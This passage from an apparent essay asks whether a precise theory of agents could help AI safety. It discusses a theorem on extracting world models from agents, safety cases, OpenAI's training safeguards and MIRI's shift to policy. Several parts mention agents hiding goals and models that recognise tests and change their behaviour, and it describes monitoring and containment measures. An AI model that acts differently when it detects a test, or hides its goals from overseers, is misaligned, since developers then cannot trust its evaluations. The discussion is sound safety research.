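Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the theory is for. Rice and Manheim distinguish four cases for highly reliable agent design:

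- **Incidental utility.** The research teaches people something useful about AI safety, whether or not other research would be more useful.
- **Deconfusion.** People cannot align advanced AI while they are confused about what agents and good reasoning are. An imprecise theory might be enough to clear up the confusion.
- **Precise specification.** A sufficiently exact theory would let people build an advanced agent from the ground up and understand how it reasons.
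- **Prediction.** An even more powerful theory would let people take any agent, including one that nobody understands, and predict roughly what it will do.

Precise specification requires that people can understand and predict at least one advanced AI system well enough to be satisfied with it, while prediction requires this for all advanced AI systems.

If heuristic systems lead, a theory for building one safe agent loses value, because to use it developers would have to give up systems that already work or delay them until the new agent catches up. A theory that covers any agent becomes more valuable, since it would apply to the systems developers have built. Deconfusion is useful whether or not heuristic systems lead, though an imprecise theory may not be enough to determine whether a particular system is safe.

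Unfortunately, prediction is also the hardest goal to achieve. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for it, although critics such as Dewey seemed to assume that this was MIRI's aim. John Wentworth does pursue it, and he compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which predicts how a gas will behave without following each molecule. In principle one could calculate the same thing from quantum mechanics, but in practice nobody can.

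A theory would be useful even if it covered only the kinds of agents that developers train. The Alignment Research Center attempts roughly this with its heuristic arguments about neural networks.

### A theorem about every sufficiently general agent

A recent theorem is a good test of whether anything precise is true of all capable agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They make no assumption about how the agent works or how anyone trained it. They do make these assumptions about the environment and the agent's behaviour:

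- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent has at least two actions.
- From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other state.
- The agent receives a goal as an input, and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action.
- For every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, where n is more than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

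Let p be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Using only the agent's choices, an outsider can then calculate an estimate of p that is wrong by at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and someone wants to recover that figure from the agent's choices. They give it a goal it can achieve in two ways: press one button and then have the door open at most six times in ten pulls of the lever, or press another button and have it open more than six times. A competent agent presses the second button, which gives it a 65% chance of success. If the dividing line moves from six to seven, the agent should switch to the first button, which now gives it a 62% chance. The switching point shows that the door opens about 70% of the time. Longer series of pulls give a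 more precise estimate.

If p is 50%, and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate must have an equally good model if it does so on goals with 901 sub-goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal even if nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

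They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This is progress towards a theory of arbitrary agents. It could also help with safety designs that need a world model, since developers could extract one from the agent instead of writing it themselves. But the theorem describes what the agent must know about its environment, while Wentworth wants to predict what the agent will do. The method needs the agent's goal as an input, so it cannot reveal a goal that the agent has hidden. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

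The assumptions are also least realistic where safety matters most. If any state can lead to any other, nothing the agent does is irreversible, which rules out Hutter's example of heaven and hell as well as most real disasters. The agent also need not have learned that a rare event can happen at all. If the event has a 1% chance of happening, an agent with a 90% success rate on goals with 101 sub-goals may misjudge that chance by up to about 1.5 percentage points. Reducing the maximum error to 0.1 percentage points would take goals with about 22,000 sub-goals.

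### Messy reasoning and tidy standards

Some researchers doubt that a precise theory of good reasoning exists. Rice and Manheim cite the researcher Jessica Taylor's summary of Christiano's views, which includes his intuition that the details of reasoning well are likely to be "messy". A good reasoner might depend on thousands of special-purpose tricks that no short theory could capture.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has a related objection. A precise theory can support others built on it, as physics supports engineering, but he expects MIRI's theories always to be too imprecise for that. To apply a theory of ideal reasoning to a real network, people would also need to know how training approximates the ideal and how that particular network turned out. A small error at each stage could make the final prediction worthless.

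Both objections are strong arguments against building an agent from the ground up. Even Russell and Subramanian expected that the best program might not be elegant. But a messy system can still obey a simple law. Gas molecules follow extremely complicated paths, yet the pressure of the gas is easy to predict. Richens and colleagues' theorem also applies to messy agents, because it assumes only that they succeed.

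Alex Zhu has suggested that the important part of MIRI's work on logical induction is the criterion, and that the algorithm matters mainly because it proves the criterion can be met. He expects an aligned advanced AI to meet the criterion while looking very little like the algorithm. He argues that the criterion captures exactly what it means for a reasoner not to get stuck in a mistake forever, since a permanent mistake is a pattern that some trader could keep exploiting. This was his own interpretation, which he had not discussed with MIRI.

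A standard of this kind would avoid the messiness objection, but developers could not yet use the logical induction criterion as one. It does not constrain a system's behavior over any finite period, so no finite test can show that a system fails it. A system that answers in polynomial time also cannot meet it.

A developer could apply a weaker version. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 mathematical claims a probability of 60%, and 750 turn out to be true. A trader who paid 60 cents per claim for a share worth $1 if the claim is true would make $150, so the model's probabilities contain an exploitable pattern. The developer could try many such traders and see which profit. Researchers already check whether models' probabilities match the facts, so the theory would add less here than Zhu hopes. It would mainly suggest more kinds of mistake to look for.

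### Could the theory speed up AI instead?

The programmer and writer Wei Dai has raised a different worry, that a better theory of reasoning might help people build more capable AI, leaving less time to make it safe. According to Rice and Manheim, he has given this as a reason for no longer working on decision theory. He still thinks such research can help people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures.

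Soares and Fallenstein accept that their research might make intelligent systems in general easier to design, but they say it would make aligned systems markedly easier to design. On this view, developers can already build capable systems without the theory and need it mainly to build safe ones.

The theory has contributed little to the leading systems so far, which makes Dai's worry less pressing than it might have seemed in 2014. Dai's worry also conflicts with Dewey's, because a theory that doesn't fit neural networks can hardly speed up their development. Both the benefit and the risk would grow if the theory started to fit them.

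The risk also depends on the kind of theory. A better rule for deciding which computations to run would immediately save developers money that they could spend on more capable systems. A test for whether a system's reasoning will stay reliable in new situations has fewer such uses, though developers who trusted the test might deploy the system sooner.

### Developers have begun to ask for arguments

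In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Twenty years later, Soares and Fallenstein worried instead that society might fail to reject unsafe ones. Whether anyone will use the theory depends partly on whether developers have to justify their confidence in a system before releasing it.

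One way to justify confidence is with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

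In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documents, and ideally full safety cases, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI acknowledges that full safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

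This is close to admitting the second premise. A laboratory test on a steel beam is evidence about a bridge because engineers have a theory of how the bridge spreads its load. AI developers have no comparable theory to connect a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after more training. A theory of bounded agents could in principle provide one.

But the guidelines do not ask for such a theory. According to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on them, a safety case should cover training for alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should look for flaws in training tasks that models could exploit, and track whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist, can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody responds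 to an urgent alert in time.

These measures consist of empirical evidence and good procedure. Mowshowitz was unsure they would be enough, but thought they would greatly improve on current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out. A theorist could help by showing when good behaviour in one situation is evidence of good behaviour in another. Tracking whether models recognise tests is a start, since test results are misleading if a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

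Developers have shown some willingness to wait. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks in August. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to gather more evidence of alignment. The company said stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, and monitoring added about 20% to the computation being monitored. In November it said its new requirements were slowing model releases.

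These are real sacrifices, but only of weeks or months. A developer that waits two weeks for better sandboxes has not shown that it would wait ten years for a theory. And OpenAI's engineers already knew how to build the measures it was waiting for.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI, which had argued hardest for the theory, came to doubt that there was enough time for it. It concentrated on the theory of agents from 2013, then on more practical research directions from 2017. At the end of 2020 Soares wrote that the newer effort had largely failed. In 2024 MIRI announced that it had changed its priorities the year before. It would now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

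MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build dangerously capable AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a late 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until general AI. Yudkowsky and Soares had gone further and concluded that people should not try to align such systems without first finding ways to enhance human intelligence.

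This is evidence against the fourth premise from people with strong reason to want it to be true. It does not show that MIRI thought the theory would be useless if finished. MIRI kept some research going, and its policy work was partly meant to buy researchers more time. A dissenting note in the announcement argued that research was still MIRI's greatest strength, and suggested using the organisation's experience with the theory of agents to develop frameworks for safety standards, which is close to how safety cases would now use it.

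The theory's value therefore depends heavily on whether governments or companies slow AI development. Suppose, again for illustration, that the theory has a 5% chance of maturing in time at the current pace, and a 50% chance if a halt gives researchers another 30 years. Multiplying these by Dewey's 10% gives a 0.5% chance that the theory significantly helps without a halt, and a 5% chance with one. A long halt could also raise the 10%, because developers could wait for a design that the theory describes instead of having to fit the theory to the systems they already had.
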